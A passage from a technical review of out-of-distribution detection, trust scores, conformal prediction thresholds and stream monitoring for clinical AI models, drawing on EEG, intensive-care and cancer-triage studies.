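| Two channels swapped | 54.9 | 49.4 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 52.1 | 75.4 |
| All channels shuffled | 52.6 | 39.1 | 77.5 | 82.3 | 72.6 | 94.2 |
| Reference: one central electrode | 51.7 | 43.5 | 85.1 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 99.8 |
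| Reference: neighbouring electrodes | 75.2 | 62.1 | 78.6 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 99.6 |
| High-pass filter, 2 Hz | 51.4 | 55.8 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.4 | 60.4 |
| High-pass filter, 8 Hz | 44.6 | 68.4 | 28.5 | 36.7 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| Low-pass filter, 45 Hz | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.0 | 46.1 | 50.7 | 82.2 |
| Low-pass filter, 15 Hz | 51.1 | 53.6 | 54.1 | 1.6 | 97.5 | 99.0 |

Softmax confidence, energy, ODIN and activation shaping (a variant of energy) were close to chance for most changes. SITN was best for every change on this dataset. The problem with smooth signals was clearest for likelihood. With fast activity removed, its AUROC was 1.6%, so the altered segments nearly always scored as more familiar than the originals. Typicality reached 97.5% on the same change. DoSE was close to typicality except on the reference changes, where DoSE was 4 to 8 points better.

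The Mahalanobis distance is the most relevant column for TRUST-LAPSE, which uses a version with a separate covariance matrix for each class. It detected changes of reference and channel order fairly well, but a high-pass filter made segments look more familiar, possibly because removing slow activity makes the signal smaller and so moves the embedding towards the class mean. Mistrust scores could therefore fall when a hospital changes this filter setting.

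Bomatter and Gouk repeated the test on data from 1,122 people at Chung-Ang University Hospital, where the task was to distinguish normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. The pattern was similar, though DoSE narrowly beat SITN on all the reference changes, the strongest low-pass filter and the two more severe levels of channel shuffling. Softmax confidence scored only 28.1% when the reference changed to one central electrode, which means the classifier was usually more confident about the altered segments, much as the seizure detector usually was about clips from other hospitals.

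Even SITN was poor at detecting the mildest filter change and two swapped channels. For known faults such as these, a direct check may be easier than a trust score. For example, one could compare the file's stated sampling rate and channel names with those the model requires. But a trust score may also catch faults that nobody has thought of.

SITN needs training data that resemble the classifier's, but it doesn't need access to the classifier, so a hospital could use it with a closed commercial product. It worked surprisingly well when the team trained the generative model on only five segments from each of 25 people, and adding people helped more than adding segments. SITN requires more computation, because working backwards takes 100 steps per two-second segment, or about 4.3 million steps for a 24-hour recording.

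### Detecting a fault and predicting an error

The classifier labelled 80.5% of the unaltered Temple segments correctly. When the team added an equal number of segments with the sampling rate doubled, overall accuracy fell to 67.5%, so only about 54.5% of the altered segments were labelled correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so very little is lost when a score rejects these segments.

Softmax confidence couldn't identify the altered segments, but it did predict errors on the unaltered ones. Low-confidence predictions were wrong more often, although accuracy also dropped at the very highest confidence. SITN identified the altered segments but gave little information about errors on the unaltered ones, except for the 1% with the most extreme scores.

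Bomatter and Gouk therefore built a system that gives an answer only if the segment passes both tests. They set the SITN threshold to reject about 1% of familiar segments, and rejected any prediction whose calibrated chance of being right was below 60%. In the table, coverage is the share of segments accepted, and accuracy is calculated on those segments only.

| Rejection by | Unaltered only: coverage | Unaltered only: accuracy | Half altered: coverage | Half altered: accuracy |
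|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Judging from the coverage figures, SITN let through only about 0.5% of the altered segments. Softmax confidence let through about 90% of them, slightly more than the 88% of unaltered segments it let through. With both tests, accuracy was the same whether or not the data contained the fault.

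This is good evidence for using both kinds of score, but doubling the sampling rate is one of the easiest faults for SITN to detect and greatly reduces the classifier's accuracy. The benefit would be smaller for two swapped channels, which SITN often misses, and for changes that SITN detects but that have little effect on the classifier. In the dementia task, for example, the low-pass filter had less effect on accuracy, but SITN detected the most strongly filtered segments with an AUROC of 99.4%.

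The accuracy figures are also imperfect because experts labelled whole recordings, and each two-second segment inherits its recording's label. An abnormal recording can contain many normal-looking stretches, so some predictions counted as errors may be reasonable for their segments.

Two smaller experiments tested the scores on real differences between people and hospitals. SITN and DoSE models trained on Temple data barely separated Temple recordings from Chung-Ang ones, with AUROCs below 55%. Models trained on Chung-Ang data did better, with AUROCs of 74.0% for SITN and 70.3% for DoSE. This may be because the broader Temple collection includes most of the patterns found at Chung-Ang. Bomatter and Gouk do not treat the hospital comparison as a test of detection, because they do not know whether the other hospital's recordings should count as unfamiliar.

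In the second experiment, they trained a classifier on one person to tell imagined left-hand movements from imagined right-hand movements, then tested it on eight others. SITN was the only score that clearly separated the training participant from everyone else. Accuracy dropped considerably for six of the eight, but it was higher for the other two than for the training participant, and SITN would have flagged those two as well. The mistrust scores based on softmax confidence were correctly lowest for those two, but the third-lowest was for a participant on whom the classifier did worse than chance.

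### Movements that the classifier never learned

Imagined movements also allow a clean test of unseen classes. A brain-computer interface uses them to control a device, and it can act wrongly if the user does something it wasn't trained to recognise. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each person on three of four classes, such as left hand, right hand and feet, then tested whether the score flagged the fourth. The person and the equipment stayed the same, so only the class was new.

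The table gives the median AUROC in per cent on three public datasets. People in the second dataset actually made the movements.

| Score | 9 people | 12 people | 62 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 59.7 | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 54.2 | 58.0 | 68.6 |
| Softmax confidence | 54.7 | 54.5 | 66.5 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 54.3 | 67.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 53.8 | 49.9 | 63.2 |
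| Gaussian density, one covariance matrix per class | 51.9 | 50.4 | 48.9 |
| DUQ (distance to class centres) | 50.9 | 49.9 | 47.2 |

Dropout was the best method overall, although it had hardly reacted to the new hospital in the tests by Wagh and colleagues. The Gaussian density score, which closely resembles the distance half of TRUST-LAPSE, was no better than guessing. Its results on the second dataset were also very uneven, and the middle half spanned 39 points. It worked for some combinations of person and movement but gave reversed rankings for others.

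Mulder and colleagues attribute the generally low figures to noise in EEG. The classifier is often unsure about familiar movements too, so uncertainty doesn't distinguish the new ones. In the largest dataset, rest and moving both hands were easier to detect as new classes than moving either hand alone, probably because the signals for left and right are roughly mirror images.

Within each dataset, most scores detected the new class better when the classifier was better at its own task. For dropout on the largest dataset, the rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. Mulder and colleagues conclude that detection will improve as classifiers do. But the pattern did not always hold between datasets. The classifiers for the second dataset were the most accurate, with an average AUROC of 95.8% on familiar classes, but softmax confidence detected new classes there with an AUROC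 of only 54.5%. On the largest dataset, the corresponding AUROCs were 91.2% and 66.5%. That dataset had nearly four times as many trials per class, so the amount of training data may matter as much as accuracy.

### Scoring a patient instead of a clip

A clinician reviewing a long recording may care more about whether the detector works for this patient at all than about single seconds. *Estimating Patient-Level Uncertainty in Seizure Detection* (Sheng Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a score for judging this. The researchers used recordings from 23 patients aged 3 to 22. For each patient, they tested a detector trained on the other patients.

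The method sorts the detector's predictions on its training data into four groups: correctly detected seizures, false alarms, missed seizures and correctly dismissed background. It then trains a small network for each group to recognise that group's embeddings. A new "seizure" prediction counts as certain if the segment fits the detected seizures, the false alarms or both, but neither of the other two groups. A "no seizure" prediction counts as certain if the segment fits the missed seizures, the dismissed background or both, but neither of the "seizure" groups. The patient's mistrust score is the share of one-second segments whose predictions don't count as certain.

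This rule checks whether a segment resembles others with the same predicted label, not whether that label was right. A "no seizure" prediction passes even if the segment closely resembles seizures that the detector missed during training. The paper justifies this by wrongly describing the missed seizures as "non-seizure" patterns.

The score nevertheless tracked the detector's performance closely. Its correlation with each patient's F1 was −0.88, so the detector tended to perform poorly on patients with high mistrust scores. A useful score should have a strongly negative correlation, but the correlation was −0.37 for a score based on softmax confidence and 0.19 for dropout. Unlike the TRUST-LAPSE seizure test, this comparison evaluates the score by whether the detector actually failed.

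The evidence comes from very few failures, and the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper states that the score found three of the five patients with an F1 below 0.5, which is 60%, but gives the sensitivity as 75%. With the cut-off at 0.7, the reported sensitivity of 83% and accuracy of 96% fit the score finding five of six failing patients with no false alarms. Missing one more patient would have lowered the sensitivity to 67%.

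## Setting the threshold for flagging a single case

A score ranks predictions, but someone must still choose the value at which flagging starts. The FPR80 in the EEG test depends on a threshold that no hospital could set, because finding the point where the score catches 80% of the foreign clips requires knowing which clips are foreign. When Bhaskhar and colleagues plotted single-case scores for a stream of audio clips, only a small gap separated the clips to accept from the clips to flag, so a slight change in the threshold could reverse many decisions.

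### A procedure that uses local data

A hospital can set a threshold with its own recent cases:

1. Hold out local cases that played no part in fitting the model, the score or its reference set. Solkhan and colleagues skipped this step, and their threshold failed on new recordings.
2. Choose a tolerable flag rate or, if the cases have labels, a tolerable error rate among accepted predictions.
3. Set the threshold that gives this rate on the held-out cases.
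4. Calculate the rate separately for each site, type of equipment and patient group.
5. Repeat the check on later cases without moving the threshold.

A flag rate is the easier target because it needs no labels. To flag 5% of cases, an engineer can sort the mistrust scores of 1,000 held-out cases and use the 951st smallest as the threshold. The flag rate on new cases of the same kind will probably be between 3.7% and 6.4%. With only 100 held-out cases, it could be from about 2% to 10%. These ranges assume independent cases. A thousand EEG clips from ten patients carry much less information than a thousand clips from different patients, and all of a patient's clips should be on the same side of any data split.

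The right flag rate depends on how many cases the staff can review. *Rainproof* (2022), which filters inputs to text generators, sets its threshold so that at least 80% of familiar data passes, on the grounds that even carefully assembled datasets contain outliers. In a hospital, that could mean reviewing up to one in five ordinary cases.

Checking the flag rate by group matters because an average can hide large differences. If children are 10% of patients, an overall flag rate of 5% could consist of 4% for adults and 14% for children. Checking the rate on later data can reveal changes over time. If it rises from 5% to 12%, moving the threshold to bring it back down would hide whatever caused the rise.

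### Why known unfamiliar examples give an optimistic result

A threshold chosen to best separate the available OOD examples from familiar cases will look good on those examples, but it may miss unfamiliar inputs of other kinds.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured this with three datasets at a time. They fitted each detector to separate familiar images from one set of outliers, then tested it on outliers from a third dataset. A network trained directly on the first two datasets separated them almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from the third, where guessing would give 50%. The detectors that could adapt most to the first outliers tended to be the most overrated.

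*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) notes that benchmarks often set a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, although a working system needs one threshold for all its inputs. In the EEG test, for example, a threshold that catches 80% of the Temple clips would probably catch fewer of the children's clips, which looked more familiar.

The same problem affects a score's internal settings, though the evidence is mixed. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately on six OOD datasets and got quite similar false positive rates on three others. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found larger effects with newer scores. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 photographs to test a score that has three settings. Its AUROC was 72% when they tuned it on random noise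 and 86% when they tuned it on slightly altered familiar images. A nearest-neighbour score, which has one setting, had the same AUROC either way, but on one test with the larger ImageNet collection its AUROC ranged from 64% to 86% depending on the tuning data.

Mondal and colleagues propose training several copies of the classifier, each without a few of the classes, and choosing the score settings that best detect the missing classes, which stand in for unseen ones. This usually improved scores that have several settings and made less difference to simpler scores. The method requires the training data and the means to retrain the model, so it is of little use for a purchased product. A seizure detector also has only two classes, so removing one leaves nothing to classify. The method optimises AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so the threshold still has to be set using familiar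 data.

The model's own mistakes could also stand in for OOD images when setting the threshold. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the threshold that best separated right from wrong predictions on held-out photographs was always stricter than the best threshold for OOD images, which makes it a cautious choice. This may not hold in medicine. The surgical classifier in OpenMIBOOD was more confident about foreign instruments than familiar ones, so a confidence threshold based on its mistakes on familiar instruments would fail to flag many of the foreign ones.

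### When unseen classes are rare

Most tests contain large numbers of unfamiliar inputs, but a hospital may see very few. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases from an unseen class, $t$ the share of these that the score catches, and $f$ the share of ordinary cases that it flags. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases belong to an unseen class and the score flags 80% of them. The first row of the table uses TRUST-LAPSE's 33.5% false positive rate on EEG. That figure comes from a test on recordings from other hospitals, so it only illustrates what might happen with an unseen class.

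| Ordinary cases flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5% | 80 | 3,317 | 2.4% |
| 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.8% | 80 | 79 | 50% |

At two minutes each, reviewing the flagged cases would take 113 hours in the first row and 19 in the second. If half of the 10,000 cases were unfamiliar, as in a balanced test set, 70% of flags would be correct even at the 33.5% rate. That would make the score far more useful, although it would be no better at distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar cases.

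The last two rows require a much better score. If the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar cases follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of unfamiliar cases while flagging 5% of ordinary ones requires an AUROC of about 96%, and flagging only 0.8% of ordinary ones requires about 99%. TRUST-LAPSE's AUROC on EEG was 77.1%.

Reviewing false flags has some value, because some will fall on ordinary cases that the model got wrong. Suppose the model misreads 10% of ordinary cases and the score does not distinguish these from the rest. About 332 of the 3,317 false flags would then fall on errors, and 12% of all flagged cases would have wrong predictions. If the same number of cases were picked at random, the share would be almost as high, at 11%.

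### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The flag-rate threshold guarantees that a new case of the same kind as the 1,000 held-out cases has just under a 5% chance of being flagged needlessly. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, and only 50 of those places lie above the 951st smallest held-out score, so the chance is 50/1,001. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the held-out and new cases together would not change their joint probabilities.

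Conformal prediction applies the same reasoning to labels. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An engineer takes $n$ labelled cases, called the calibration set, and calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to each correct label. For a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these values, where

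$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 99 cases and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest value is 0.7, the set for a new case includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An EEG clip with a seizure probability of 0.85 gets only the label "seizure", while a clip with a seizure probability of 0.6 gets both labels. A system can accept the first prediction and flag the second.

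*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) explains that the coverage guarantee does not apply separately to the accepted predictions, those with a single label. In a two-class task, a method can reach 90% coverage by giving 80% of cases one correct label, 10% one wrong label and 10% both labels. One in nine accepted predictions is then wrong. In an extreme case that the guarantee still allows, the method gives both labels to 90% of cases and one wrong label to the rest, so every accepted prediction is wrong.

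Mehrtens and colleagues recommend a method that directly controls the error rate among accepted predictions. It finds a confidence threshold $\lambda$ such that, with high probability over the choice of calibration cases, the share of accepted predictions that are wrong is at most $\alpha$, the error budget.

### A certified threshold in intensive care

In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of threshold with their own trust rule. Their main model uses the first 24 hours of data to predict whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours, and 22.2% of its predictions on 1,000 test patients were wrong. The trust rule combines the model's confidence with automatic ratings of its explanation and of how well it fits clinical guidelines. The two ratings hardly varied between patients, so 99.4% of the rule's decisions matched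 those of a plain confidence threshold that released the same number of predictions.

To certify a threshold, the team tried 26 confidence values from 0.50 to 1.00 on half of the test patients. If $m$ predictions pass a value and $e$ of them are wrong, the value is certified when

$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(m,\alpha)\le e\big)\le \frac{0.05}{26}$$

The left side is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were $\alpha$. Dividing by 26 corrects for trying 26 values, since one might pass by luck. The team then used the lowest certified value on the other half of the patients and repeated the process with 1,000 random splits.

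| Rule | Predictions released | Wrong among those released | Splits with nothing released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rule, no guarantee | 76.5% | 18.4% | 0% |
| Certified, 20% budget | 15.0% | 13.3% | 49.9% |
| Certified, 15% budget | 0.7% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
| Certified, 10% budget | Almost none | Too few to measure | 99.9% |

The certified threshold is strict because a low error rate in the calibration sample could be due to chance. With a 10% budget, 200 accepted calibration cases may contain at most 8 errors, or 4%. Even with no errors, at least 60 cases must be accepted. For the same reason, a 20% budget released few predictions even though the trust rule's error rate was 18.4%. Among 500 patients, that rule would release about 383 predictions, with about 70 errors. A rule with a true error rate of 20% would do that well by chance about one time in five. Yu and colleagues note that a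 larger calibration sample would allow more predictions to be released.

However, the result at 10% was poor mainly because the model was often confidently wrong. The trust rule released 141 of the model's 222 errors. A certified threshold cannot correct such errors, but it shows that the model is not ready to act alone within that budget.

Models that predicted death in hospital did much better. With a 10% budget, the certified threshold released between 86% and 97% of their predictions. But only about 11% of patients in the main dataset died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be wrong about 11% of the time. A model can therefore meet a budget that counts all errors equally and still miss many of the deaths.

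### What a shift does to the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that new patients resemble the calibration patients, an assumption that fails when the data shift. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) calibrated conformal sets for five kidney disease models on 60 patients from a hospital in India, aiming for 90% coverage. Coverage was 80% to 98% on other patients from that hospital and 21% to 25% on 97 patients in Boston.

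One model gave every Boston patient a single label and was right for 23.7% of them. The same proportion had kidney disease, which suggests that the model labelled everyone as ill. In the Indian data, 62.5% of patients had the disease. The test was unusually harsh, because seven of the 24 input variables were missing in Boston and Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian patients. The result shows that a guarantee can fail this badly, but it doesn't measure the usual size of the failure.

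Coverage also varied widely on COVID-19 data in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026). On validation data it was close to the 90% target, ranging from 84% to almost 100% across tasks, but it later ranged from 12% to 100%. Good coverage before deployment therefore gave little indication of which tasks would fail.

A change in how common each class is can break the guarantee even if the images look the same. Mehrtens and colleagues showed this by changing the proportions of tumour and normal tissue in a test set. They also found that coverage fell short on slides from two clinics that had supplied no training data, and that recalibrating on 1,000 images from those clinics restored it. Recalibration is the most straightforward remedy, but it requires labelled images from every new site.

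Other methods try to adjust for the shift. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) lists several:

- Weighted methods give more influence to calibration cases of a kind that is more common at the new hospital. If children were 10% of the calibration set but make up 40% of the new patients, each child counts four times and each adult two-thirds of a time. This assumes that the same input still has the same chance of each label.
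- Localised methods give more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new one.
- Adaptive methods keep updating the calibration as new results arrive, so they depend on prompt labels. In the COVID-19 study, an adaptive method restored coverage, but the sets became much less informative.

None of these methods can add a class the classifier lacks to the prediction set. If a stroke patient's scan reaches a classifier whose only labels are "Alzheimer's" and "normal", no possible set contains the correct label. At best, the system flags the scan because the set contains both labels or neither.

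Even without any shift, a guarantee that holds for the whole population can also fail for part of it. In a hypothetical example from Mehrtens and colleagues, coverage is 90% overall, but 92% for white patients, who make up 95% of the total, and 62% for Black patients. In their own test on skin lesions, coverage was too high for ordinary moles and too low for all the other classes, including melanoma. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain-imaging methods, recommends calibrating each group separately for this reason. That requires enough labelled cases in every group, which are hardest to get for rare diseases.

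### An audit of conformal triage

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can affect patients. The study took models that predict whether someone with lung cancer will die within two years and applied them to a second group of patients with a lower death rate. Conformal triage releases a patient without review if the prediction set contains only "survives", marks them as urgent if it contains only "dies", and otherwise refers them for ordinary review.

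The second group had 123 patients, of whom 28 died. The team repeatedly split these patients into three parts. They used the first to correct the model's probabilities for the lower death rate, the second to set the conformal threshold, and the third to count what happened to patients. Using the same labels for more than one of these steps could have made the results look too good.

| Model based on clinical data, 90% target | Sent to review | Deaths released without review | Overall coverage |
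|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, before correction | 100% | 0% | 91.7% |
| One threshold, after correction | 42.5% | 39.0% | 91.0% |

A manager who looked only at workload and coverage would have welcomed the correction. Review fell by more than half and coverage barely moved, yet the system released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Coverage allows this because deaths are the minority. When a share $\pi$ of patients die, a miss rate of $\alpha$ guarantees coverage among them of only

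$$1-\frac{\alpha}{\pi}=1-\frac{0.10}{0.228}\approx 56\%$$

A second model, based on measurements from the scans, released 41% of the patients who died, and this share was the same with and without the correction.

Setting a separate threshold for each outcome reduced the share of deaths released by the clinical model to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of patients to review because there were too few deaths to calibrate on. At a 10% miss rate, the formula for $k$ requires at least nine labelled deaths, and with fewer the method can never rule out "dies". The calibration part had 31 patients and seven deaths on average. To have a 90% chance of at least nine deaths, a hospital would need 55 calibration patients at this death rate, or about 1,300 if the event affected 1% of patients. Even with 61 calibration patients and about 14 deaths on average, the method still sent 85% of patients to review.

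The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from repeated splits of the same 28 deaths, and the team excluded patients whose two-year outcome was unknown. The weakness in overall coverage follows from the formula, so it does not depend on those numbers. A hospital that lets a system release cases should therefore count the released patients who have the condition, as well as the cases the system flags.

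## Watching a stream of cases for change

When a hospital changes its EEG filters or starts using a new scanner, many cases change at once, but each mistrust score may look unremarkable on its own. Bhaskhar and colleagues therefore gave TRUST-LAPSE a second stage that calculates a sequential mistrust score by comparing recent mistrust scores, as a group, with those of known-good samples.

### How the sequential score works

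The first stage turns each case's embedding into a single mistrust score. The second stage works on those scores:

1. It draws samples at random from the training data or the coreset and stores their mistrust scores. This reference window stays fixed.
2. It takes the scores of consecutive cases from the incoming stream, which form the sliding window.
3. It compares the two windows with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the scores in one tend to be higher than in the other.
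4. It moves the sliding window along by one case and repeats the test.

Bhaskhar and colleagues used windows of 25 scores for images and 50 for audio and EEG. They report that the results changed little with window sizes between 15 and 30 for images and between 40 and 60 for audio and EEG. They test the scores rather than the embeddings because such tests lose power when each case consists of many numbers.

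The Mann–Whitney statistic $U$ counts the pairs in which the recent score is higher than the reference score. With $n$ scores in each window and no change in the data, its mean and standard deviation are

$$\mu_U=\frac{n^2}{2},\qquad \sigma_U=\sqrt{\frac{n^2(2n+1)}{12}}$$

Two windows of 25 scores each give 625 pairs, so the mean of $U$ is 312.5 and its standard deviation is about 51.5. If the recent scores are higher in 450 pairs, then $z=(450-312.5)/51.5\approx2.7$. The test is two-sided at the 5% level, so any $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a change. Dividing $U$ by the number of pairs gives the AUROC between the two windows, here 72%.

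How soon a score is available depends on where the window is placed. In the formula, the window starts with the case being scored and continues into later ones, so the score for a one-minute EEG clip would be ready about 49 minutes after the clip. Elsewhere in the paper, the window covers the last few samples, which gives a score immediately but one that mostly describes earlier cases.

### What a window gains and what it misses

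A score that separates single cases poorly can still detect a change in a group of cases. The table shows the formula's results for the AUROCs from the EEG seizure test, with a window of 50 clips, all from other hospitals.

| Score | AUROC for single clips | Average $z$ for 50 clips |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST-LAPSE | 77.1% | 4.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.7% | 2.5 |
| Softmax confidence | 35.8% | −2.4 |

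These values assume that the clips are independent and that the reference window resembles new clips from Stanford. Softmax confidence did worse than guessing on single clips, but a two-sided test would still detect the change in most windows, because it reacts to unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. Bhaskhar and colleagues plotted the windowed TRUST-LAPSE score beside the single-case scores of the other methods and found that it separated familiar from unfamiliar stretches most clearly. Since only TRUST-LAPSE used a window, its advantage may come largely from the window. Bhaskhar and colleagues leave the use of windows with other scores to future work.

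Testing cases in groups misses isolated extreme ones. Among 25 recent scores, an ordinary one is higher than about half of the 25 reference scores, and the most extreme one possible is higher than all of them. Replacing an ordinary score with an extreme one therefore adds 12.5 to $U$ and only about 0.24 to $z$. Even a far higher score would add no more, because the test uses only the order of the scores. If the other scores are ordinary, nine of the 25 cases must be extreme before the test detects a change. When 1% of patients have a disease that the model never learned, a window of 25 contains an average of 0.25 such patients. A stream alarm will miss them, so the hospital still needs flags for single cases.

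Partial or slight changes are also hard to detect. If a fifth of the clips in a window of 50 come from another hospital, the average $z$ for TRUST-LAPSE falls from 4.7 to 0.9. For an 80% chance of detecting a slight change that affects every case, with an AUROC of 55% between old and new scores, each window would need about 520 scores. Longer windows make it possible to detect smaller changes but take longer to fill.

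The Mann–Whitney test can also miss a change in spread. If half of the recent scores move above all the reference scores and half move below them, $U$ stays at 312.5. The method also works with other tests, and Dolin and colleagues list several in their guide to monitoring clinical AI. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions, and they recommend the Anderson–Darling test where shifts in rare events matter. Neither test can distinguish a single unseen-class patient from an ordinary outlier.

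### The simulated streams

Bhaskhar and colleagues simulated 1,000 streams of 10,000 samples for each kind of data. They built the streams from blocks of 50 to 5,000 samples and chose at random, with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7, whether each block was familiar or unfamiliar. The sequential score labelled every sample "trust" or "flag", and a stream's error was the share of its samples with the wrong label.

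| Data | Streams with under 10% error | Streams with under 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | Over 73% | Over 93% |
| Audio | Over 85% | Over 97% |

Image streams did better still, with nearly 99% of samples labelled correctly in over 95% of streams. These are good results for abrupt changes, but a 20% error limit is sometimes easy to meet. When the probability is 0.2, about four-fifths of the samples are of one kind, so a monitor that gives every sample that label has an average error of 20% without detecting anything.

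The scoring rule also favors the method, because a delay in detecting a change does not count as an error if it is within one window length. This is reasonable for a block of 5,000 samples, but the shortest blocks in the EEG and audio streams are exactly as long as the window, so the allowance can cover a whole block.

The simulation also labelled samples in a way that a live monitor could not. The paper describes a test at the 5% level, but the simulation used k-means clustering to divide a whole stream's Mann–Whitney scores into a low group and a high group. A live monitor would not yet have the later scores. K-means also produces two groups when there is only one kind of data. With blocks of 5,000, a stream has just two blocks, and at a probability of 0.5 they are of the same kind half the time. If both were familiar, the clustering would still flag part of the stream. A hospital that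 hopes for months without a change needs a fixed threshold, and the simulation does not show how well one would work.

The order of the samples is even less realistic. Bhaskhar and colleagues shuffled the test data before building the streams, so a window of 50 EEG clips normally mixed many patients, even though they justify the sequential score by noting that consecutive inputs, such as EEG clips, tend to be related. At the bedside, 50 consecutive one-minute clips come from one person. If the mistrust scores of any two clips from the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 clips would carry about as much information as two independent ones. The Mann–Whitney test assumes that all 50 are independent, so it could report a change simply because this patient differs from the average patient.

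One remedy is to build each window from different patients, for example by averaging each patient's scores. The monitor would then detect changes in the hospital's population or equipment, but it would need 50 patients to fill a window. The simulation also left out gradual drift, such as an ageing population or a deteriorating sensor. Dolin and colleagues list gradual drift as an open problem for the field and leave dependence between cases over time to future work.

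### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level wrongly reports a change in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. A stream of 10,000 samples, or about one week of one-minute EEG clips from one bed, requires almost 10,000 tests, so about 500 false rejections are expected. Neighbouring windows of 25 scores share 24 of them. This overlap does not change the expected number of false rejections, but it makes them come in runs, so staff would see fewer than 500 separate alarms.

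The actual number of false rejections depends heavily on luck, because every test uses the same reference window. By a rough calculation for windows of 25, a perfectly representative reference window would lead to about 60 false rejections in 10,000 tests, but about one reference window in 20 would be unusual enough to cause more than 2,000. Bhaskhar and colleagues suggest comparing the stream with several reference windows, which would reveal an unusual one. A much larger reference window would also help, and would take little extra work because the samples already exist.

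A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor less sensitive. To keep the chance of any false rejection in 10,000 tests below 5%, a simple correction divides the 5% by 10,000. The test then rejects only when $z$ reaches about 4.6, which for windows of 25 corresponds to an AUROC of 88% between recent and reference scores. Testing only when a window has filled with new cases reduces the 10,000 tests to 400, and the expected false rejections at the uncorrected 5% threshold to 20, but slows detection.

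A hospital may also run separate monitors for each site, patient group and input variable, which further raises the chance of a false alarm. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the proportion of alarms that are false across all monitors as data arrive.

### When the reference window comes from training data

These calculations assume that new, unchanged cases have the same distribution of mistrust scores as the reference window. The design of the method, rather than an experiment, gives reasons to doubt this when the reference window comes from the training data.

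The network has already fitted its training samples, so their embeddings may be more typical of their class than those of new patients. The class means and covariances also come from the coreset, so its samples lie closer to those means than new cases do. This is the same overfitting that spoiled the cough threshold of Solkhan and colleagues. In the similarity half of the score, unless the software excludes a coreset sample's match with itself, every reference sample drawn from the coreset has a perfect similarity of 1, which few new cases will reach.

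A moderate difference would cause constant alarms. If new, unchanged clips scored higher than the reference clips in 65% of pairs, the average $z$ for windows of 50 would be 2.6. The simulation could not reveal this problem because k-means uses only differences within a stream. If all the Mann–Whitney scores are too high by a similar amount, the two groups remain just as easy to separate.

A safer reference window would contain only cases that were not used to train the model or fit the score, preferably recent ones from the same hospital. Before using the monitor, engineers can run it on another set of unchanged cases and count the false alarms. Bhaskhar and colleagues allow users to replace samples in the reference window, but if users do this after every alarm, the monitor will gradually stop flagging the change.

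### A real change may be harmless

Even a correct stream alarm shows only that the data have changed. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested how often such changes come with a loss of accuracy in tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Each monitor received batches of 128 cases, and its AUROC was the chance that it scored a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one.

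The table shows four datasets on which accuracy changed by less than 4.8 percentage points, the threshold Nguyen and colleagues set for a harmful shift. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a standard test of whether two groups of samples have the same distribution.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Nearest neighbour | MMD | Mahalanobis | Energy | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
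| Hospital readmission in diabetes | +2.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 93.4% | 100% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.4% |
| Census income | −3.1 | 92.6% | 100% | 96.8% | 72.2% | 83.3% |

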